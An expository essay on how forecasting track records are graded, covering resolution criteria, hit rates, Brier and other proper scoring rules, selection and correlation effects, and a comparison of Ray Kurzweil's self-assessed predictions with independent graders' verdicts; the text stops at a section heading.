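# How forecasting track records are graded, and by whom

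## What a forecasting track record consists of

A forecasting track record is a set of past predictions with a judgement of how each one turned out. Forecasters often condense the record into a single number, usually the hit rate, which is the number of predictions graded correct divided by the number counted. A US Army weather forecaster published such figures in 1884, and futurists, political analysts and developers of AI systems publish them today.

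Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has one of the best-known hit rates. He told Fortune (2017) that of 147 predictions about 2009, written in the late 1990s, "86% were correct". The figure comes from his own grading in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), which combined 115 predictions graded "entirely correct" with 12 graded "essentially correct".

A reader needs to know how the grading worked before believing the figure. Anyone who turns old writing into a percentage has to choose which statements to collect, how to split them into countable units, what each one means, when its deadline falls, which grades are available and who awards them. Two honest people can make these choices differently and report very different numbers for the same forecaster.

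### Six choices behind one percentage

Kurzweil's 147 predictions all come from one book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and all concern one year. That makes them a better sample than the remembered successes on which most arguments about long-range forecasting rest. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence on behalf of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and found that believers usually list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics list a few that failed badly. A rule for inclusion, such as "every dated statement in this chapter", guards against this selection if it is fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes.

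Graders must then split the collected statements into individual predictions. In one sentence, Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and that people would commonly have them embedded in clothing and jewellery. If graders count this as one prediction, it fails if either half fails, but if they count it as two, he earns a point for the easy half. There is no natural unit for counting predictions, and counts of the same book differ. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports a self-assessment that covered 108 predictions.

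Vague wording causes more trouble. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true in one decade if wide access means thousands of people, and in a later decade if it means millions or billions. Another forecast from 1964 was for "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, with no standard of reliability. Vagueness matters only when reasonable readings lead to different verdicts. The prediction is then undecidable, and the grader must drop it from the count, mark it wrong or pick a reading. By contrast, anyone with the right data can check the 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

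Graders can disagree about whether a prediction met its deadline. Kurzweil argues that his book dated its predictions by decade, so he counts a prediction for 2009 as "essentially correct" if it was likely to come true a year or two later. A grader who reads "2009" as the end of 2009 would not count these 12 near misses, which leaves 78% of the predictions correct.

The near misses also show how the grading scale affects the total. Kurzweil used four grades (correct, essentially correct, partially correct and wrong), and the headline figure combines the top two. A grader limited to "right" and "wrong" would have had to count each near miss as one or the other, and a grader who gave partial credit would have reached a different total.

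### Resolution criteria

Forecasters can settle most of this in advance by writing resolution criteria, the rules for what would make a prediction true or false, by when and according to which source. Metaculus, an online platform where people submit probability forecasts, asks writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define their terms, name an authoritative source, put the date in the text, work through borderline cases and say what happens if the source stops publishing. It also recommends the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. A clairvoyant couldn't settle "Will the US decline as a world power?" but could say whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

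Take the vague sentence "AI assistants will be common". It may already be true. In a February 2026 survey, roughly half of US adults said that they ever use AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). But only 24% used them daily and 4% "almost constantly", as the same survey showed in Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). At work the daily figure is lower still: Gallup (2026) puts it at 16% of US employees. A forecaster could point to the first number and a critic to the last. A gradable version might read:

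> Will at least 50% of US adults say they use AI chatbots about once a day or more often, in a Pew Research Center survey conducted between 1 January and 31 December 2028? If Pew runs several surveys, the latest counts. If Pew changes the wording, the result still counts as long as the published answers separate daily users from everyone else. If Pew asks only some adults, the grader converts the result to a share of all adults. If Pew has published no usable figure by 30 June 2029, three survey researchers, named before forecasting opens, choose the most similar national survey. If they find none, the question is void.

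The threshold is about twice the 2026 level. The rules about wording are needed because Pew's 2024 question asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, and Pew put it only to those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Gallup would be a poor automatic substitute because it measures use at work. The panel has a precedent in a Forecasting Research Institute question, reproduced in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. That question asks what share of US work hours a future round of a St. Louis Fed study will estimate as assisted by generative AI, and lets an expert panel choose a similar study instead.

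Making the question more precise also narrowed it. The rewritten version covers only what Americans tell a pollster about chatbots, so a forecaster who had in mind assistants built into cars and phones could be marked wrong even if what they predicted happened.

Wording that is too loose or too tight has caused problems in practice. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. By the end of 2021, the meanings of "regularly" and "restaurant" were so unclear that the bet needed an arbiter. The same paper describes an overly tight question about a North Korean missile launch. The launch took place, but the question resolved "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never gave it.

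Sources can also stop providing data. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert check 100 machine-written questions. Three could not be settled for lack of data, in one case because a US government shutdown had halted its collection. On Metaculus, where people write the questions, about 8% are annulled. No list of details will anticipate everything, and *Systematizing epistemics*, a discussion of how to resolve forecasts, describes the alternative of stating general principles at the start and agreeing on a procedure for deciding details as they come up. This keeps the question closer to what its writer meant but gives the grader more discretion.

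### From grades to scores

The classic case of a misleading hit rate is from 1884. John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, had forecast up to twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
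| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's hit rate was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. (Meteorologists call this figure accuracy. They often keep "hit rate" for the share of actual tornadoes that the forecaster predicted, here 28 of 51, as CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* does.)

The base rate is how often events of the same kind happen. For tornadoes in this table it was 51 / 2,803, or 1.8%. Two months after Finley's paper, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who always predicted "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley had some skill, since tornadoes followed 28 of his 100 warnings and 100 random warnings would have caught about two. The hit rate still ranked him below a rule that required no skill. Gilbert proposed a measure that subtracts the successes expected by chance, and Finley scored 0.216 out of a possible 1 on it. Hit rates can mislead in the same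 way on modern platforms. According to Bosse and colleagues, about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "yes", so answering "no" to everything gives a hit rate of about 70%.

Probability forecasts allow other measures, such as calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and seven happen, the match is exact. If only four happen, the forecaster was overconfident. Ten events are weak evidence, however, because if the true chance of each were 60%, seven or more would still happen about 38% of the time. Good calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. Muehlhauser gives the example of a person who assigns 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin.

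The Brier score measures the distance between each probability and what happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the score for one event as (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. If seven of ten events forecast at 70% happen, the average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

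The score takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who worried that forecasters were "playing the system" by issuing whatever forecast would score best. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave them no reason to. The general name for such a score is a proper scoring rule. Under one, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p, the expected score is

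q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The reported probability p affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. If the rule instead used the plain distance between p and y, without squaring it, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

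A hit rate measures how often the favoured outcome happened, while a Brier score measures how close the stated probabilities were to events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares two imaginary forecasters with expected Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.40. An event with a true chance of 60% would produce those scores if one forecaster said 60% and the other said 100%. Both favour the same outcome, so their hit rates are identical, but the second forecaster's higher Brier score penalises the unwarranted certainty. That penalty matters more than the hit rate to someone deciding how much to stake on a forecast.

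Neither number means much alone, because both depend on how hard the questions were. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which sets out rules for a contest between AI forecasters, notes that the second term of the formula, q(1 − q), is the lowest score anyone can expect. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and just under 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance. A mediocre forecaster given easy questions can therefore score better than one who knows the exact odds on hard questions.

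A forecaster's score is easier to interpret beside that of another forecaster who answers the same questions. Brier's example used ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his original scale of 0 to 2 (twice what today's version would give). It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% would have done worse, scoring 0.42. The real forecaster did better by telling wet periods from dry ones. Brier added that nobody knows the 30% beforehand, and that a fair comparison would use past climate records. A constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.44.

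For long-range predictions, Muehlhauser suggests using as a baseline either a poll of educated people taken at the time or a simple extrapolation of the existing trend, and reports that such baselines are often missing. Kurzweil's self-assessment has none, and his predictions carry no probabilities, so they cannot be given a Brier score.

### Who does the grading

Forecasters who grade themselves know best what they meant, but they also have a reputation to protect. This conflict of interest shows when a prediction's wording is open to interpretation. For example, Kurzweil predicted that translating telephones would be "commonly used" by 2009, and defended the prediction by citing phone apps that went on sale in the second half of that year.

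A forecaster's allies and critics, such as business partners and rivals, also have a stake in the score, and they can raise or lower it by choosing which predictions to count. Kurzweil complains that one commentator listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out almost all the rest. Critics are still useful for finding failures that the forecaster passed over, but a list of failures doesn't show how common they are.

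Disinterested graders gain nothing from either verdict. Metaculus's rules aim for this by letting only its administrators resolve questions, never the people who wrote them. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine assessors regraded Kurzweil's predictions, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", less than half the figure Kurzweil had given himself. Disinterested graders can still be careless or misinformed. Even an automated grader, which has no stake in the result, can make mistakes. A human expert checked 100 questions graded by the one Bosse and colleagues built and found 4 errors.

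The remaining kind of grader is a counterparty with money at risk. A counterparty isn't neutral, but its interest runs against the forecaster's, so both sides have reason to agree on the wording beforehand and to contest a generous reading afterwards. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 on whether a computer would, by 2029, pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can be mistaken for a human in conversation. They negotiated elaborate rules for the test. In his self-assessment, Kurzweil imagines a computer that fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. He would still grade his prediction "essentially correct" in that case, although Kapor would win the bet under its rules.

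## How grading choices change a score

Graders who follow different rules can give the same forecaster very different scores. An invented record shows how large the differences can become, since the predictions and the events can stay fixed while the rules change. Suppose that in 2000 a forecaster published 40 statements about the year 2020, and that a careful grader sorted them at the end of 2030:

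- 8 were clearly true, but 4 of these had already been true in 2000.
- 8 were near misses, which came true in 2022.
- 14 were clearly false and had still not come true by 2030.
- 10 were undecidable.

### One record, eight hit rates

| Grading rule | Calculation | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count only clearly true statements as hits, out of all 40 | 8/40 | 20% |
| Drop the undecidable statements | 8/30 | 27% |
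| Drop the undecidable statements and give near misses half credit | 12/30 | 40% |
| Drop both the undecidable statements and the near misses | 8/22 | 36% |
| Drop the undecidable statements and count near misses as hits | 16/30 | 53% |
| Count near misses and undecidable statements as hits | 26/40 | 65% |
| Do the same, but merge the 14 failures into 4 | 26/30 | 87% |
| Remove the already-true statements and count everything doubtful as a miss | 4/36 | 11% |

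The hit rate ranges from 11% to 87%, although nobody disagrees about what happened. Readers can work out any of these figures if the forecaster publishes the number of statements in each class, but not from a percentage alone.

Dropping undecidable statements rewards vague wording. If the forecaster had worded seven of the failures too vaguely to judge, those seven would have left the count too, and the rate would have risen from 8/30 (27%) to 8/23 (35%). Counting undecidable statements as misses removes that advantage but marks down some claims that may have been right. A grader can also report both extremes. With near misses counted as misses, the record scores 20% if every undecidable statement is false and 45% if every one is true. More research into the events of 2020 won't narrow that gap, because the uncertainty is about what the forecaster meant.

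The 87% figure depends on how the grader counts failures. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* describes a block of four statements in which the last three require the first. If the first fails, the forecaster may count all four failures as one mistake. In the invented record, 11 of the 14 failed predictions might have depended on everyone owning display glasses. Merging those 11 into one leaves four failures and gives a success rate of 87%. This is reasonable, but successes also come in blocks. If the grader merged the 26 hits in the same proportion, the rate would return to 65%.

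Easy statements also raise the rate. Another commenter, who had helped to grade Kurzweil, marked a prediction about intelligent long-distance roads false and a paired prediction, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, true. The second earned a full point although it required nothing to change. The same is true of half of the clear hits in the invented record. Removing such predictions is fairly safe, because a grader can check whether a statement was already true in 2000. Removing "obvious" predictions is riskier, since many things look obvious only afterwards. Even a prediction of no change can show skill if most people at the time expected a change, so comparing predictions with other forecasts from the same year is better than relying on a grader's sense of what was easy.

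### Selective counting

All eight rules start from the same 40 statements. A forecaster who chooses which statements to show can get a much higher score. Someone who got 20 of 500 predictions right, a hit rate of 4%, can truthfully advertise only the 20 successes. Including five of the failures would still produce an apparent hit rate of 80%.

A track record can also mislead because of how the forecaster was selected. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin flips, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so on average one person will have a perfect record. That person has hidden nothing, and an auditor who checked all ten guesses would find no fault, but a reader who doesn't know about the other 1,023 people could mistake luck for skill.

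*The Superinvestors of Graham-and-Doddsville*, by the investor Warren Buffett, describes a national coin-flipping contest. If 225 million Americans call a coin flip each morning and the losers drop out, about 220,000 are left after ten days and 215 after twenty. Buffett expected some of the 215 to write books about their method. He then presented several investors who had beaten the stock market for years, and said their records were different because he had identified them as superior investors in advance, the most recent more than fifteen years earlier. He would have advised his audience to "stop reading right here" if he had picked them that morning from thousands of records.

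The chance that someone gets a perfect score by luck depends on how many people compete, and that number is often hard to know. An article in the magazine Significance tested Buffett's own results against those of an imaginary coin-flipping orangutan, and warned that extreme assumptions could turn him into "either an oracle or an orangutan". The number of competitors is one thing that has to be assumed. If ten people each guess ten coin flips, the chance that at least one gets them all right is about 1%. With 1,024 people it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is 99%. Nobody keeps a register of everyone who has tried to predict the future and given up, so the number for a famous forecaster is a guess.

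Dramatic events also affect which forecasters get noticed, because people look afterward for those who predicted them. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for foresight. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes the incentive this creates. A doomsayer who predicts a crisis every year attracts no attention while the economy does well, but gets television interviews and book sales if a crisis comes.

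Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, used a simulation to measure how grading only the highest outcomes changes forecasters' scores. The outcomes varied randomly around a level that changed from case to case. One forecaster knew the level each time and predicted it. Another, the "extremist", always predicted 2.5 above the level, which was far too high. Over 10,000 cases, the informed forecaster's average squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. When the researchers looked only at the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average squared error of 1.61 against the informed forecaster's 2.12.

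Tichy's remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster predicted. For a crisis forecaster, this means taking all the years given a 10% chance of a crisis and checking whether a crisis came in about one in ten of them. Grouping by outcome makes even a perfect forecast look biased. In Tichy's supermarket example, every item that sold no units on a given day must have had a forecast that was too high, because a realistic sales forecast is above zero.

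By the same reasoning, a rule about which predictions to count should use only what people knew when the forecaster made the prediction. Dropping near misses fails this test, because a grader can't identify a near miss until the date has passed. In the invented record, dropping them raises the hit rate from 27% to 36% without adding any hits.

### Correlated predictions

A complete list of predictions can still provide less evidence than its length suggests. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* imagines a forecaster who makes 1,000 predictions about computer performance in 1,000 consecutive minutes. The predictions would almost certainly succeed or fail together, so a score of 1,000 out of 1,000 would be little more evidence than one correct prediction. Buffett makes the same point about the coin-flipping contest. If every family of ten copies the father's call, the 215 winners come from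 only 21.5 families, and their shared surnames aren't evidence of inherited talent.

The size of the effect follows from the variance of an average. Let n predictions have the same chance of success, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always share the same result. Correlation multiplies the variance of the hit rate by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The list is therefore worth only

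n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent predictions. With 40 predictions and a modest correlation of 0.2, that comes to 40 / 8.8, or about 4.5. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error of the hit rate (the typical size of its random error) grows from 8 percentage points to 23.

When a forecaster's predictions are correlated, extreme records become more common, and the people with extremely good ones are the ones who advertise. Correlation does not favour forecasters on average, because a shared assumption can make many predictions fail as easily as it can make them succeed. To judge an extremely good record, a grader has to ask how many separate things the forecaster got right. Buffett anticipated the objection that his investors' successes were not separate. They had all learned from Benjamin Graham, but he pointed out that they owned very different stocks, so they had not simply copied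 one person's calls.

### Predictions that can fail in only one direction

The prediction "A computer will write a prize-winning novel" has no deadline, so the forecaster can keep asking for more time until it happens, after which the prediction is permanently true. By contrast, "No computer will write a prize-winning novel before 2050" looks correct every year that passes without such a novel, and only one written before 2050 can refute it.

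The score for both kinds of prediction depends on when the grading takes place. Imagine 20 technologies, each with a 5% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already. An optimist says all 20 will arrive but gives no dates. A sceptic says none will arrive within 20 years. After five years, an average of 4.5 technologies have arrived. The optimist has 4.5 hits and no failures, while the sceptic is right so far about the other 15.5, or 77%. After 20 years, 12.8 have arrived, and the sceptic's rate has fallen to 36%. An early audit would have made the sceptic's predictions look good, though they were poor from the start because each technology had a 64% chance of arriving within 20 years.

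Even when predictions have deadlines, grading them early can inflate the score. A prediction that something will happen by 2040 can come true in 2030, but it can't fail until 2040. An audit in 2030 that includes every prediction with a known result will therefore count hits but no misses among such predictions. Graders can avoid this by including only predictions whose deadlines have passed, and leaving out the rest even if the event has already happened. The same rule keeps a sceptic from getting credit in 2030 for predicting that something won't happen before 2050.

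### What a doubtful outcome does to a proper scoring rule

Graders still influence scores when forecasters give probabilities and are graded with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe about the outcome the grader will record. When the outcome may be unclear, they have to predict the grader's decision as well as the event.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that an event has a 0.3 chance of clearly happening, a 0.4 chance of ending in doubt and a 0.3 chance of clearly not happening. Let g be the probability that the grader says "yes" in a doubtful case. The chance that the grader records a "yes" is then

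r = P(clear yes) + P(doubtful) × g = 0.3 + 0.4g.

The expected Brier score for a report p is (p − r)² + r(1 − r), just as for an ordinary event, so the best report is p = r.

| How the grader treats doubtful cases | Best report |
|---|---|
| Always "no" (g = 0) | 0.3 |
| "Yes" half the time (g = 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Always "yes" (g = 1) | 0.7 |

The forecaster's beliefs about the event are the same in every row. With a grader who always says "yes", someone who reports 0.3 can expect a score of 0.37, while someone who reports 0.7 and knows no more about the event can expect 0.21. The second forecaster scores better only because they predicted the grader better. *AlphaBet* (2026) treats proper scores as a training signal for AI forecasters, and a lenient grader would train such a system to predict lenient verdicts.

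Voiding doubtful questions doesn't restore the original meaning of the forecast. Lerch and colleagues explain that a proper scoring rule stops being proper when a case's weight depends on its outcome. Void questions aren't scored, so the best report is the chance of a clear "yes" divided by the chance of any clear outcome. In the example, that is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.5. If the chances were instead 0.3 for a clear "yes", 0.6 for doubt and 0.1 for a clear "no", the best report would be 0.75, even though the event had only a 30% chance of clearly happening.

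According to Rethink Priorities, cautious forecasters and those who joined out of interest in the subject may stay away when a hard-to-predict arbiter settles ambiguous questions. Voiding questions also discourages people, since they may get nothing for their work. The prediction market Augur deals with this by selling a separate contract that pays out if a question is invalid. Traders can buy the contract as insurance and use its price as a warning of poor wording. An early version of Augur also attracted scammers, who wrote invalid questions to profit from them.

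An organiser can get similar information without a market by asking forecasters for the probabilities of a clear yes, a doubtful case and a clear no. Brier's original score covers questions with more than two outcomes, so it can grade all three together. Forecasters would then not need to mix their guess about the grader into their forecast of the event, though someone would still have to decide which cases were doubtful.

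### The case for and against partial credit

A case can be doubtful even when the facts are clear, because the prediction was only nearly right. The eight near misses in the invented record came true two years late on a twenty-year forecast, an error of 10%. Someone who had planned a factory or a career around them would have lost little. A strict grader gives them the same mark as the 14 predictions that had still not come true in 2030, which discards information about how well the forecaster understood the subject.

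The problem with improvising partial credit is that the grader already knows how near each miss was. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* asks how many years late a prediction has to be before it is wrong, and how anyone could set that number objectively. A grader who sets it after the event can choose three years to help the forecaster or one year to hurt them. There is also no principle that makes half a point the right credit for a near miss, and giving each one 0, 0.5 or 1 point changes the invented record's score from 27% to 40% to 53%.

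A precise formula can go wrong too. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher, Rüter and colleagues, 2023) describes the ViEWS competition, which asked researchers to forecast changes in monthly deaths from armed conflict in Africa. To recognise forecasts that at least got the direction right, the organisers introduced a score that measured the distance between forecast and outcome and added a penalty when the two pointed in opposite directions. Changes of less than about 5% did not count as having a direction. No entry beat a model that always predicted "no change".

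Bracher and colleagues show that a forecast of little or no change can never incur the penalty, so forecasters gain by moving their numbers towards zero. In one of their examples, a forecaster is 62% sure that deaths will rise by more than the 5% margin and has a middle estimate of 0.12 on the competition's logarithmic scale, but the forecast with the best expected score is only 0.06. In a test covering 2017 to 2019, the organisers' own combination of models had a much lower squared error than a forecast of "no change" (0.559 against 0.800) but did worse on the new score (0.385 against 0.374). The judges relied mainly on squared error, which the organisers had announced in advance.

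Announcing the measure also tells forecasters which number to give. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters. A statistician knew how the prices arose and forecast the true average each day, while an optimist always said 5 and a pessimist always said 0.05. Their mean errors were as follows, with lower numbers better:

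| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

A different forecaster wins on each measure, although only the statistician knew anything about what was being forecast. The average is the best forecast under squared error, but the median, which the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below, is best under absolute error. When Gneiting let the statistician adapt the forecast to each measure, the statistician's absolute error fell to 0.86 and the error divided by the forecast fell to 0.75, the lowest scores in those two columns.

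A suitable measure for technology forecasts is the number of years between the predicted date and the actual one. The organiser should ask for a median date and count errors in both directions, whether the event comes earlier or later than predicted. If only events that came later counted as errors, a forecaster could get a perfect score by naming the year 3000. The rules must also cover events that have not happened by the time of grading, for example by treating them as if they happened in the year of grading. The median is still the best answer under this rule as long as it falls before the grading date.

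Suppose the forecaster in the invented record had agreed to these terms in 2000, with 2020 as the median date for every statement and 2030 as the year of grading. Without the undecidable and already-true statements, there are 26 to score. If the four remaining hits arrived in 2020, the average error is (4 × 0 + 8 × 2 + 14 × 10) / 26, or 6.0 years. A rival with the same four hits and 22 predictions that had still not come true would average 8.5 years. Both have a strict hit rate of 4 out of 26, but the average error credits the first forecaster for the near misses without anyone having to define "near".

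Forecasters who can give probabilities for a range of dates can earn this credit more precisely under the continuous ranked probability score, which Lerch and colleagues describe as a sum of Brier scores over every possible threshold. For dates, the grader asks for the chance that the event will have happened by the end of each year, then adds up the yearly scores. A forecaster who is certain the event will happen in 2020 gets a penalty of 2 if it happens in 2022, one point each for 2020 and 2021. A forecaster who gave 25% by 2019, 50% by 2020, 75% by 2021 and 100% by 2022 gets 0.06 + 0.25 + 0.56, or about 0.9. If the event had happened in 2020, the certain forecaster would have scored a perfect 0 and the cautious one about 0.4.

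No measure is right for every purpose. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that even standard measures can fail to encourage good forecasting, and that judging people by calibration can penalise useful forecasts. Measuring error in years misses the shortfall when a prediction comes true on time but in a weaker form. If a forecaster expected half of all households to own a device and 40% did, the natural measure of the error is ten percentage points. The forecaster and grader need to agree on that scale beforehand.

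## Ray Kurzweil's predictions, graded by himself and by others

Several people have graded Kurzweil's forecasts, mostly those in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), so comparing their scores shows how much depends on the grader. The book describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 twice in 2010. In 2013 the researcher Stuart Armstrong published the verdicts of nine volunteers on the same predictions, and those of a second group on Youtopia, a website that gave people points for volunteer work. In 2020 Armstrong recruited 34 people to grade the predictions for 2019. In 2022 Dan Luu, a software engineer who writes a technical blog, graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions.

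| Grader | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 about 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 about 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 171 about 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 with various dates | 7% | 93% |

"Right" includes the predictions that Kurzweil called "essentially correct" and the volunteers' ratings of "weakly true". Where a row adds up to less than 100%, the graders called the rest partially correct or couldn't decide. The volunteers' figures are percentages of all the ratings they gave, not of the statements.

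The first four rows cover the same predictions for 2009, but the graders divided the text into different numbers of statements. Armstrong had earlier counted only 63 paragraphs of predictions in the chapter on 2009. Dividing the text more finely explains only part of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' scores. Armstrong's list had 25 more statements than Kurzweil's longer list. If all 25 had been false and Kurzweil's verdicts on the rest had stood, he would still have scored 127 out of 172, or 74%.

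The last two rows cover different material, so the 7% and the 86% are not directly comparable. The 2020 volunteers graded predictions that looked twenty years ahead instead of ten. Wikipedia's list mixes predictions for 2009 and 2019 with older ones for the early 2000s and one for 1985, and it leaves out many that Kurzweil counted.

### Kurzweil's own grades

Kurzweil gave his first count in reply to a blogger, Michael Anissimov, who had listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. The science journalist John Rennie described the exchange in IEEE Spectrum. Kurzweil objected that the book contained 108 predictions. He rated 89 of them entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct", 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off, and 1, which he had meant as a joke, wrong.

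By October he had divided the text into 147 predictions. His score fell from 94% to 86% because he now called 17 predictions partially correct instead of 3. He still counted 3 failures.

Kurzweil defends his near misses by arguing that he dated his predictions by decade and that graders should remember what his critics expected. According to him, they said his predictions were off by decades or centuries, rather than a few years, or would never come true.

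Kurzweil imagines, for example, a computer that passes the Turing test in 2033, four years too late for him to win his bet with Mitch Kapor. He points out that Kapor never argued that 2033 was the right date.

This point is fair when two views are being compared, since a forecast that misses by four years after three decades is much better than one that misses by a century. But it supports measuring errors in years and comparing them with a rival's errors, and a hit rate does neither. The point also doesn't help with most of the 147 predictions. For example, Kurzweil graded as correct his prediction that portable computers would become much lighter and thinner, which few critics can have said would never happen.

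Kurzweil and one of his critics judged the same missed prediction differently because the critic measured the error in speed and Kurzweil measured it in years. Kurzweil had expected a top supercomputer to reach 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations a second) by 2009. The critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that it was off by a few years, since IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine that would begin operating in 2012. That machine was to be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest one in 2010. If speeds double every year, a computer that arrives three years late represents the same error as one that arrives on time with an eighth of the predicted speed, so both descriptions can be accurate.

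### Three verdicts and the words they depend on

Many of Kurzweil's other gradings depend more on the meaning of a single word than on the timing of events. He marked as correct his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". His evidence includes phones in shirt pockets, music players worn on sleeves, health monitors woven into underwear, hearing aids, and a sports shoe with a microprocessor in the sole. He argues that "commonly" does not mean all computers would be like this, and that "personal computers" should not mean only the products that shops sell under that name.

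Whether the prediction came true depends on the word "embedded", which Kurzweil does not defend. A phone carried in a pocket is not embedded in the clothing, and neither are the gadgets in one of his examples, a jacket with 18 pockets. The shoe and the underwear do have computers built into them, but he gives no evidence that many people wore them. He also cites an estimate that about 500 million processors went into wearable products in 2009. That would make embedded chips common, but if any chip counts as a personal computer, ordinary digital watches had fulfilled the prediction before he made it.

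Rennie raises the same difficulty about a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over many of the functions of computers, this had already happened when he spoke, because smartphones and pocket computers had been on sale for years.

Kurzweil graded a second prediction slightly more cautiously, as essentially correct. It said that people would "typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", joined in a network. His example was someone at a desk who might have a phone, a camera, a music player and a headset in their pockets, and a computer and a printer in front of them, which makes six devices. He got "close to a dozen" by counting the processors inside them, and expected chips with two, four or eight cores (processing units) to push the number past twelve very soon.

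The verdict therefore depends on what counts as a computer. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* objected that a multicore processor is only one computer, and would have been in 1990 too. Rennie counted anything with a microprocessor as a computer, but still doubted that many people carried a dozen. He also asked how many of these devices were networked, beyond a phone and its wireless earpiece. The verdict also depends on what "typically" means. The same commenter would call a thing typical only if its absence were surprising, but thought that Kurzweil used the word for anything whose presence was unsurprising.

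The third prediction was "Most portable computers do not have keyboards", which Kurzweil marked correct. It is plainly false if portable computers are laptops, but Kurzweil includes music players, cameras, phones, tablets and handheld games, most of which had no full keyboard. The original passage gives his reading some support because it describes devices that make phone calls, give directions and monitor the body. A forecaster writing in the 1990s also had no settled name for a smartphone, so it would be unfair to hold him to later product categories.

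Kurzweil changes the meaning of "portable computer" between the date of his prediction and 2009. He says that every portable computer had a keyboard when he made the prediction, which is true only of laptops. Under the broader definition he uses for 2009, plenty of portable computers in the 1990s already had no keyboard. Rennie notes that computers operated with a stylus had existed since at least the 1980s and that pocket organisers appeared in the mid-1990s. The prediction fails if "portable computer" means a laptop at both dates. It may well come true if the broad definition is used throughout, but it then describes a much smaller change.

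Everyone in these three disputes agrees about what people were carrying in 2009. Better sales data would not settle the disputes, except perhaps over how common smart clothing was.

### The volunteers' grades for 2009

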